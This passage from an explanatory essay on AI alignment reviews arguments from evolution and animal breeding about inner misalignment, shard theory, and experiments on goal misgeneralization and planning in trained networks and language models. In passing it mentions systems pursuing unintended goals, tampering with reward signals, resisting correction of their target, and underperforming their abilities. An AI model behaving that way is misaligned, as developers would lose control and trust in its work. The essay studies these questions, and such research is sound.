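Soares separates this claim from a more controversial one, that the future would be poor if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. He expects a mismatch to grow as a system becomes more powerful and explores more extreme options. He adds that it would not help to point out that evolution never wanted anything, because an AI might dismiss its makers' intentions as too incoherent to count. The claim about a poor future needs assumptions that the human case doesn't support, particularly that the system would face little resistance and would push its preferred outcomes to an extreme. A person with many competing wants often settles for a reasonable amount of each.

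### How closely training resembles selection

The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities extend to many new situations but its good behaviour does not. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* sets out a comparison with human evolution. Evolution produced brains that learn far faster than evolution itself, and human abilities then grew explosively, so gradient descent might likewise produce something that improves faster than gradient descent can change it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects this comparison, arguing that evolution and gradient descent act on different things.

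Pope explains the human case by arguing that animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, and that selection only slightly changes the next generation's inherited starting point. Some birds and whales learn songs from one another, but human culture allowed people to keep far more of what earlier generations had learned, which removed an unusually large obstacle. AI training has no similar obstacle, because each update stays in the network.

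The same difference affects goals because, as Turner argued, genes cannot directly specify most of what an adult will want. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth at most 2 bits, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, using the system's errors on particular examples. Pope therefore thinks that a person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison with training.

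This is a strong objection to a close analogy with evolution, but it does not show that precise control over parameters gives precise control over goals. If the cleaning robot trains only in rooms without plants, removing dust from the room and filling its bag earn the same reward. Gradient descent can then make the robot very good at cleaning without separating the two goals. An observer of a broody hen has the same problem telling whether her behaviour is directed at warm eggs or at chicks. Developers can add rooms with plants, but first they have to realise that the difference matters.

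The comparison with human learning also doesn't support the idea that systems inherit the objective they are trained on. People learn partly from innate reward signals, but most don't devote their lives to producing those signals. They may refuse a drug they know would be intensely pleasurable, and they come to value friends, music or their work. Similarly, a trained system might learn values related to its rewards without learning to value reward itself.

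Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from evolution. In their supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they say that human love and friendship depended on features of natural selection that gradient descent lacks. AI systems imitate human text and solve artificial problems, but they don't have to find mates or live in bands of foragers. These differences may be a reason not to expect human-like kindness from an AI, but they also make humans a poor guide to the goals it would have instead.

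### Selective breeding as a better comparison

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested animal breeding as a better comparison than evolution, because developers deliberately shape a system's training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely keep these traits across the current range of human ability, though the process might still fail at much higher levels of ability.

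A 2026 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book developed this idea using dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs release more oxytocin in response to human faces and have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Breeders choose the conditions in which they test their animals, as developers choose training data and rewards. But breeders have to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent can use each example to correct a network. A language model can also learn a concept such as human welfare, which a dog's genome cannot specify. However, understanding a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it, so a superintelligent dog might replace its owner with someone better at throwing sticks.

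In *The Standard Analogy*, Doomimir, who defends the evolutionary argument, points out that breeding can also go wrong. Insects selected for small populations came to eat larvae, though one might have expected them to lay fewer eggs. Choosing the hens that laid most in a shared coop produced aggressive birds that reduced their neighbours' output. Simplicia answers that the breeders had not thought carefully enough about what they were rewarding. The hen case supports her, because breeders later found a remedy. In the 1990s the American geneticist William Muir selected whole family groups of caged hens by their joint performance, and annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9% within a few generations.

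Breeders could detect the problem by counting dead hens, but a fault that has not yet appeared is harder to correct. Doomimir argues that ancestral humans would have looked well suited to spreading their genes until their surroundings changed. Similarly, developers train an AI to produce answers that look good to them, so answers that look good are weak evidence of its underlying aims. He also stresses that humans are the only known case of an optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

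Simplicia replies that developers can supply much more detailed guidance than evolution could. Fitness provides little information about which desires a person should have, whereas a language model learns from billions of examples of expected output. When developers then train the model with rewards, they often penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. She also thinks an alien observer of early humans could have predicted that they would care about sex, sugar and fun.

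Doomimir doubts that more detailed guidance would be enough. He supposes that a good future requires 100 bits of information about an AI's goals, enough to pick out one possibility in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), and that making a system act more like a person might supply only a few of those bits. The calculation depends on the figure of 100, for which he gives no evidence, and it treats all possible goals as equally likely before training. Simplicia thinks that an approximately right set of goals might preserve most of what matters. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much error would be tolerable, which we cannot learn from evolution or breeding.

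### From a possible mismatch to a likely one

The human case is a counterexample to the claim that a system always aims at what the process that produced it optimises for, but it cannot show how often the two aims differ. A reader of Cannell's essay distinguished three claims. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first, that a system need not want what its training rewards. Hardly anyone believes the second, that it could never want this. People mainly disagree about the third, that a catastrophic mismatch is probable, and the reader would not estimate how probable it is without knowing more about the learning method.

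A simple calculation shows how little one case can contribute. Suppose someone has no idea how often such processes fail to pass on their criterion, and treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Their initial estimate of the chance of failure is 1/2. After observing one failure it becomes

(1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

Even this increase depends on the assumption that AI training is the same kind of process as natural selection. Hens, chicks and mice do not add many independent cases, because natural selection produced all of them and the same difficulty in making fitness a goal applied each time.

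Sotala made a related distinction after discussing his essay with Gao. He accepts that a system may keep a learned goal after circumstances change what that goal achieves, but rejects the claim that human evolution gives strong reason to expect behaviour almost unrecognisably different from what training favoured. The critic of January 2026 also accepts that a mismatch is possible, but thinks evidence about actual AI systems should now outweigh the analogy with evolution. Similarly, someone estimating the casualties of a particular war would look at the armies involved before the average for all wars.

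Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods unlike evolution, is likely to run into complications. That may be true, but the human example alone cannot establish it. Establishing it would also require evidence about how networks generalise or a good theory of what training favours.

### What reward leaves behind

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that in common training methods, reward is better understood as a signal that changes the system. The signal strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the system need not represent the reward at all. Many people instead picture reward as a prize that an AI wants and learns how to get.

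The simplest version of a policy-gradient method, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards its actions earn, shows how this works. After an action, the change in the network's parameters is

Δ*θ* = *αR* ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*).

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *α* for the size of the learning step and *R* for the reward. The last term is the direction in which changing the parameters most increases the log probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. The reward multiplies this change, so a larger reward increases the action's probability more.

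Suppose that one parameter, *θ*, controls whether a robot reaches for a cup, and the probability of reaching is 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)). With *θ* = 0, the robot reaches half the time. When it reaches, learning increases *θ* by the step size times the reward times 1 minus the probability of reaching. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, *θ* rises to 0.5 and the probability of reaching becomes about 62%. With a reward of 2, the probability becomes about 73%. In both cases the robot becomes more likely to reach for the cup, but it has no parameter that stands for reward.

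Turner and Pope later developed this idea into "shard theory", an account of how values might form. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which rewards strengthened it. In one of their examples, a baby reaches for juice and tastes it. The taste strengthens the tendency to reach when juice is nearby, and later learning may add ways of finding juice that is out of sight. An adult has many shards, for things as different as food and friends, and they can compete or combine. Training an AI might therefore produce a bundle of motives tied to particular situations instead of one overall objective. The hen's hunger and broodiness are a similar mixture, though they came from selection rather than from rewards during her life.

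Turner's explanation of the update shows that reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal, but it does not show which goals training will favour. Turner did not claim that an AI could never want reward. If developers train on thousands of tasks and often change the scoring rules, a system that works out what the scorer will reward might do better than one that relies on separate habits. Training would then favour an inner representation of reward or of something close to it. Experiments on networks are needed to find out whether this happens in practice.

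His account also changes what the argument from evolution implies. A system that doesn't aim at its training objective isn't necessarily a failure, because developers usually want the rewarded result and not the reward. The owner of a cleaning robot, for example, wants clean rooms. A robot that wanted its reward signal might learn to tamper with it, while one that cared about clean rooms would have no reason to.

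### Hinton's proposal for maternal instincts

Some people have drawn hope rather than a warning from evolution. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks AI will become more intelligent than people and that trying to keep it submissive will fail. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such an instinct, but considered research on it urgent.

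Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, supported a version of the idea. He proposed building objectives such as empathy and obedience to people into AI, and compared them to animal drives. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing at the same conference. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and ability to make their own decisions.

The research on parenting makes Hinton's example less reassuring. Babies influence their mothers because selection favoured mothers who responded to them, since helping a baby usually helped spread the mother's own genes. Nothing comparable connects an AI's success to human welfare unless its developers create that connection. Maternal care also varies with circumstances, as infanticide in mice and humans shows. An unrelated individual can exploit even strong care, as a cuckoo chick does with a reed warbler.

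A defender could reply that developers needn't copy the evolution of motherhood. Breeders made dogs attached to people without giving the dogs a parental role, and AI training might reward care more directly. But developers would have to decide what counts as care. If they rewarded signs that a person had been comforted, they might produce a system that preferred people to need comforting. Li's concern about independence also applies, since adults don't want the kind of care that babies need. An AI that looked after people would need to recognise when to leave them alone, as ring doves do with their growing squabs.

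## Whether trained systems contain goals or only learned drives

A trained network could reach a goal in two ways. On the search hypothesis, it represents the goal and searches for actions that reach it. A system trained to look after people, for example, might contain a state that stands for a person's welfare and work out which actions would improve it. On the cue hypothesis, the network has learned separate responses to particular features of its input, and these reach the goal in training although nothing in the network represents it. The same system might respond to cues such as a sad face or a request for help in ways that together usually leave people better off. Such responses would be the network's counterpart of instincts and drives.

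A system can perform well in training whether it contains goals or only learned drives. The two hypotheses predict different behavior when a familiar route is blocked or a familiar cue appears in the wrong place. Researchers can also look inside some networks for signs of a plan.

### A lander that follows red ground

A system that does no search can still pursue the wrong end skillfully, as Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020). Suppose that developers train a simulated spacecraft to land on a pad between two flags, and that they always paint the pad red. The lander might learn to run its left thruster at 45% and its right at 50% when it detects red to its left, to do the reverse when red is to its right, and to run both at 35% when red is directly below. It doesn't score outcomes or compare plans. If it later flies over a red crater and a blue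 pad, it will still steer accurately into the crater.

Barnett adds that "mistaken about the pad" is only one interpretation of the lander's behavior. Since it located the red ground correctly, one could equally say that it had a goal its developers did not intend. So there is no reason to expect the fault to disappear as the lander learns more about the world. Much the same is true of mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt.

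Such a system can be more complex than the lander. Barnett imagines one that matches situations to responses, where the responses include proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris. In the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger objected that this is just an optimiser whose objective depends on the situation. Barnett answered with the example of a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent a single objective that this person maximises, as one could for a calculator, but that objective would explain nothing. Hubinger thought such piecewise objectives were natural and fairly easy to find inside a network. He also suspected, though he was unsure, that a system needs optimisation to become capable enough to pose a serious risk.

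The lander shows that a system can misbehave competently without search. Hubinger's point about capability still has some force. If the left thruster lost half its power, the lander's fixed settings would no longer bring it to the red ground, but a lander that had information about the damage and searched for new settings could still get there. The more capable version also proves the theorem and finds the route by searching, even if the fault lies in the rule that determines when it does either.

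### Degrees of search

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski applies a distinction to trained systems that is similar to his earlier one between selection and control. He calls a learned optimiser a mesa-searcher. His broader term, mesa-controller, covers any learned system that effectively steers towards an objective, whether it searches or uses something simpler, such as memorised actions. He argues that the two are equally worrying if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

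Demski also doubts that there is a sharp line between searching and remembering, and describes a range between them. Suppose, for example, that a system has to find the number *x* that makes (*x* − 3)² as small as possible. It could try every whole number up to 1,000 and keep the best. It could start from a guess and improve it using the slope and curvature. It could use calculus, setting the derivative, 2(*x* − 3), to zero and solving for *x*. Or it could look up the answer, 3, in a stored table. All four methods give 3, but if the problem changes to (*x* − 5)², the table still gives 3 while the others give 5.

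Calculus solves this problem by working from a statement of it, without trying any options. So a system can represent a goal, and adjust its actions when the goal changes, without searching in any ordinary sense. This possibility lies between the two hypotheses, and several of the experiments below seem to show something like it.

Demski gives another reason why a represented goal may matter more than search. There is little reason to expect a system that has learned one bad response to learn others that serve the same end, unless something in the system connects them. For example, the red-seeking lander would do nothing to stop an engineer from repainting the crater, but a system that represented reaching red ground as its goal might, if it understood what repainting would do.

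Whether training tends to produce search is disputed. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that search uses computation and memory that the network could have used to run a better policy. An instruction to search for the best action can be short, but the paper argues that gradient descent does not favour short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. Gradient descent might still favour other kinds of goal-directed control. A reader replying to Barnett asked why humans evolved the ability to search if bundles of simple rules work equally well in complex surroundings. Both arguments are reasonable, and the balance probably depends on the task. Memorised responses suit a few situations that recur often, but no network could store a good move for every chess position. *Context-dependent consequentialism* suggests that a single system might look ahead when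 it plays chess but only repeat jokes it has come across, so whether a network searches or responds to cues may vary between its abilities.

### The coin and the cheese

The best-known experiments on the subject are now several years old and used small networks. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still coped well with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

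A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the standard way still got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the agent probably collected most of these coins because they were on its path.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. Pursuing either of the two goals earned the same reward in the other levels, so only these few levels distinguished between them.

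The result shows that the agents had learned to reach the wrong place, but it is weaker evidence about how they did so. They could have been moving right whenever the way was clear, or searching for a route to the end of the level. A difference between two parts of each agent slightly favours the cue hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor, which chose the agent's moves, had learned to move right, whereas the critic, which estimated future reward to guide training, had learned to value a particular location. If the network had held a single represented goal, the two parts would probably have agreed. But the critic does not choose moves, so the disagreement does not reveal how the actor works.

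In another of their games, agents had to find keys in a maze and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this only delayed their reward. This closely parallels the human liking for sugar. As in CoinRun, however, a network that searched for keys would behave much like one that was drawn to each key it saw.

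In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the internals of one of the networks from the same project. The network controlled a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close, and straight-line distance mattered even when walls made the path long.

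The researchers identified eleven channels, which are grids of numbers inside the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. Editing these channels let them partly redirect the mouse to places they chose. They also recorded how the network's internal numbers differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse largely ignore the cheese.

This network had an inner state that represented the cheese's position and guided the mouse towards it, which meets the usual conditions for a represented goal. But the researchers found several goals that depended on the situation. The pull towards the cheese also weakened with straight-line distance, which looks more like a hungry animal's attraction to food it can smell than a search for the shortest route. The mouse's behaviour therefore does not fully fit either the hypothesis that trained systems contain goals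 or the hypothesis that they have only learned drives.

### Plans inside a box-pushing network

The clearest evidence for search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained on puzzles with four boxes on an 8 × 8 grid. Its designers gave it no planning procedure and no model of how the game works. However, it had three layers and ran three rounds of computation before each move, which left time for planning.

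Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the results affect what it does. They first looked for plans in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether and from which direction the player would later step onto each square of the grid, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. Each probe used only the 32 activations that a layer held for one square and had just 160 adjustable parameters. Similar probes given the visible board instead did far worse, so most of the information about future moves must have come from the network's own processing.

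The readings from the whole board, taken together, usually formed connected paths from boxes to marked squares. Bush and colleagues watched these paths develop. Several grew at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a marked square. In some puzzles the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network fifteen extra rounds of computation, the paths predicted the player's later moves more accurately.

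A path that a probe can read might still have no effect on behaviour. To test this, the researchers designed puzzles with a short route and a longer one that the network would normally avoid. They edited the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones the player would never step on, or from which a box would never move. They also added the pattern for a first step or push along the longer route. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they tried random patterns of similar strength.

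| Layer edited | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results with the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the probes' patterns worked better in every case. The researchers stopped adding the directional pattern once the player had taken the first step, or the box had moved. The network then found the rest of the longer route by itself, which is hard to explain if it was only following a series of local triggers. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues reported related behaviour in a similar network, which sometimes walked in circles in difficult puzzles and so gained extra time to compute.

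These results favour the search hypothesis, at least for this network and this game. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest, because it consists largely of individual examples in which a better route replaces a poor one. The architecture also helped, since each layer kept the layout of the board. Bush and colleagues report similar signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

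Researchers can find a plan in a network without knowing what goal it serves. The planned paths end at marked squares, which in training were always the correct places for the boxes. If the marks had always been next to a wall, the network might have learned to plan routes to squares beside walls. It would then head for the wrong place, as the CoinRun agents did, but would be better at overcoming obstacles on the way.

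### A language model and a useless key

The networks in these games never received instructions, so training must have produced whatever goals they had. A language model usually gets its goal from a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, to move through grids to a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and then gave one move at a time.

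The agent chose worse moves in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This is evidence against a simple directional habit, like the CoinRun agents' tendency to run right, because such a habit would help in some orientations and hurt in others.

Arghal and colleagues then put a locked door across the route and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

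That last figure is less striking in context, because 97.2% of the model's moves were optimal on average, and wrong moves towards the key made up only about 2% of the total. Random errors would also often go towards the key, since two of the four possible directions usually bring a player closer to any given square. In a further test, the grid had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about a hundred pairs of runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

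Together, the tests suggest a real but modest pull toward keys. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress, and that this association sometimes competes with the task in the prompt. If so, the pull would be rather like a drive whose cue no longer brings its usual benefit.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt makes keys prominent. It describes how keys and doors work, stresses that the player must have the key before opening a door, and gives an example grid containing both. A person who had just read these instructions might also head for the key before noticing that there was no door. If this explains the effect, the effect is little evidence of what training had left in the model.

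An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the prompt's wording. One version could leave out keys but keep the letter K in the grid with a bare label. If the pull persisted, learned associations would be the likelier cause. Another version could keep the instructions but replace the key with an invented object that opens doors. If the model went out of its way for that object just as often, the emphasis in the prompt would be enough to explain the result. A third could state that the grid has no doors, much as experimenters in devaluation studies teach a rat that a food is no longer worth having. If the pull survived this change, it would be more like a drive than if it vanished.

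### Maps and plans in the language model

Arghal and colleagues also looked for inner states that might guide the model's moves. They recorded its activations just before and just after it reasoned, and trained probes to identify what each square of the grid contained. A probe that could combine activations in complicated ways was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The better probe rarely missed the goal or the player, but it often gave the same label to neighbouring squares. Its predicted positions were on average less than two squares from the true ones, even on the largest grids. The model therefore seems to hold a rough map that preserves the important locations better than the walls.

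The map might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were poor in the real grid would have been good if the decoded map had been accurate. A wrong move made for this reason would be evidence that the model had a false belief rather than no goal. But at every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded map. This is unsurprising, since the model had access to the real grid in its prompt throughout. Either the probe recovered the map poorly, or the model did not rely on that map alone.

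To look for plans, the researchers trained another probe to predict the next ten moves at once. Its best version predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5% from activations before reasoning. The activations before reasoning were more informative about longer sequences, though the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1% of cases, and a probe that was right about each move independently 41.5% of the time would succeed in about 1.2%. The activations therefore held some information about the sequence as a whole. This could be a plan, but paths through a grid often continue in a straight line, and rough information about the goal's direction would also help to predict several moves.

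Attempts to change the model's behaviour were less successful than in Sokoban. The researchers took activations from a run in which the goal or the player was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying into a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying into all layers at once did change it, but only at the part of the prompt that described the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so this result gives little evidence about whether the model had a plan.

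These results fit a model that keeps track of its goal and sometimes looks a few moves ahead, but they support the search hypothesis much less strongly than the Sokoban results do. Part of the search may also take place in the written reasoning, where the model can name a route and reject it. Arghal and colleagues used a low reasoning setting because otherwise the model often failed to finish on difficult grids. When they hid parts of the grid until the player came near, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, revisited places it had already been and headed for known dead ends. It reasoned mostly about the next step and seldom mentioned earlier ones. This looks like poor search, though newer models may do better.

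### Goals in the prompt and goals left by training

The experimenters chose the square that GPT-OSS-20B had to reach in the grid, so its success shows that it can take on a goal from a text and act on it for many steps. It cannot show what the model would pursue if nobody had given it a goal, or whether training left it with a goal that happened to agree with the instructions. A model whose only goal was to follow instructions, one whose goal was to get good ratings, and one with no lasting goal could all take the same path. To learn about goals left by training, researchers would have to keep the prompt the same and vary the training, as in the experiment with randomly placed coins, or use a prompt that conflicts with a suspected goal.

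A study by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) has the same limit, but it distinguishes a model that is unable to do a task from one that does not fully use its abilities, which raw success rates cannot do. As Rajcic and Søgaard explain, the method first estimates a model's capabilities in controlled settings and works out how well it could do the task with them. Suppose that a model has to pick the tallest of five blocks from unreliable measurements. Choosing at random succeeds 20% of the time. If separate tests suggest that the model could succeed 90% of the time by measuring carefully, but it succeeds only 55% of the time, it has achieved (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or half, of the possible improvement over chance.

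Everitt and colleagues tested models from three companies on tasks with blocks and found that most performed worse than their abilities allowed. Encouraging prompts helped only moderately, and a model that fell short on one task tended to fall short on others. These results are evidence of how fully models pursue a goal they are given, but they don't help decide whether the models contain goals or only learned drives. A system that searches for ways to reach a goal might stop searching too soon, and a system of learned responses might lack a response that makes it measure the blocks again.

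Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that developers had not put into the prompt. They repeatedly asked language models to choose between two outcomes, such as different sums of money or numbers of lives saved, and tested whether a single scale of value could explain the answers. The fit was better in larger models. Some of the scales were disturbing. One model appeared to value lives in some countries above lives in others.

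This kind of coherence is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its choices would form a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) one time in four. Ten outcomes contain 120 such triples, so random answers would produce about 30 circles. But a model could avoid circles altogether by following a very simple rule, such as always choosing the outcome described in more positive words. The cue hypothesis can therefore explain the result as well as the search hypothesis can.

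Critics have also questioned whether models' answers reflect stable preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported in 2025 that answers to questions about values can change considerably with small changes in how researchers present the questions. Forced-choice questions also require a model to pick an option even when it is indifferent. Even stable answers would show only a model's stated preferences. To count as goals, those preferences would have to direct the model's actions, which a questionnaire does not test.

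A study from January 2026 approached the question through mistakes. Alexander Hägele, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues asked whether capable models fail in a consistent direction, as one would expect if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They divided a model's error into bias, which stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer,

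average squared error = bias² + variance,

and the incoherence of the errors is the share that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its incoherence is 1.

In the models Hägele and colleagues tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The effect of model size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

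This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models automatically come to pursue one wrong goal consistently, but it does not favour cues over search. The red-seeking lander and the CoinRun agents keep making the same mistake, so their errors would count as highly coherent, though the lander has no represented goal and the agents may have none. A system that searches can be incoherent if its search ends somewhere different each time. Most of these tasks also came with instructions, so a goal left by training would affect the errors only if it conflicted with the task. A model with a strong goal that it had no chance to pursue in the test would make the same mistakes as a model without that goal.
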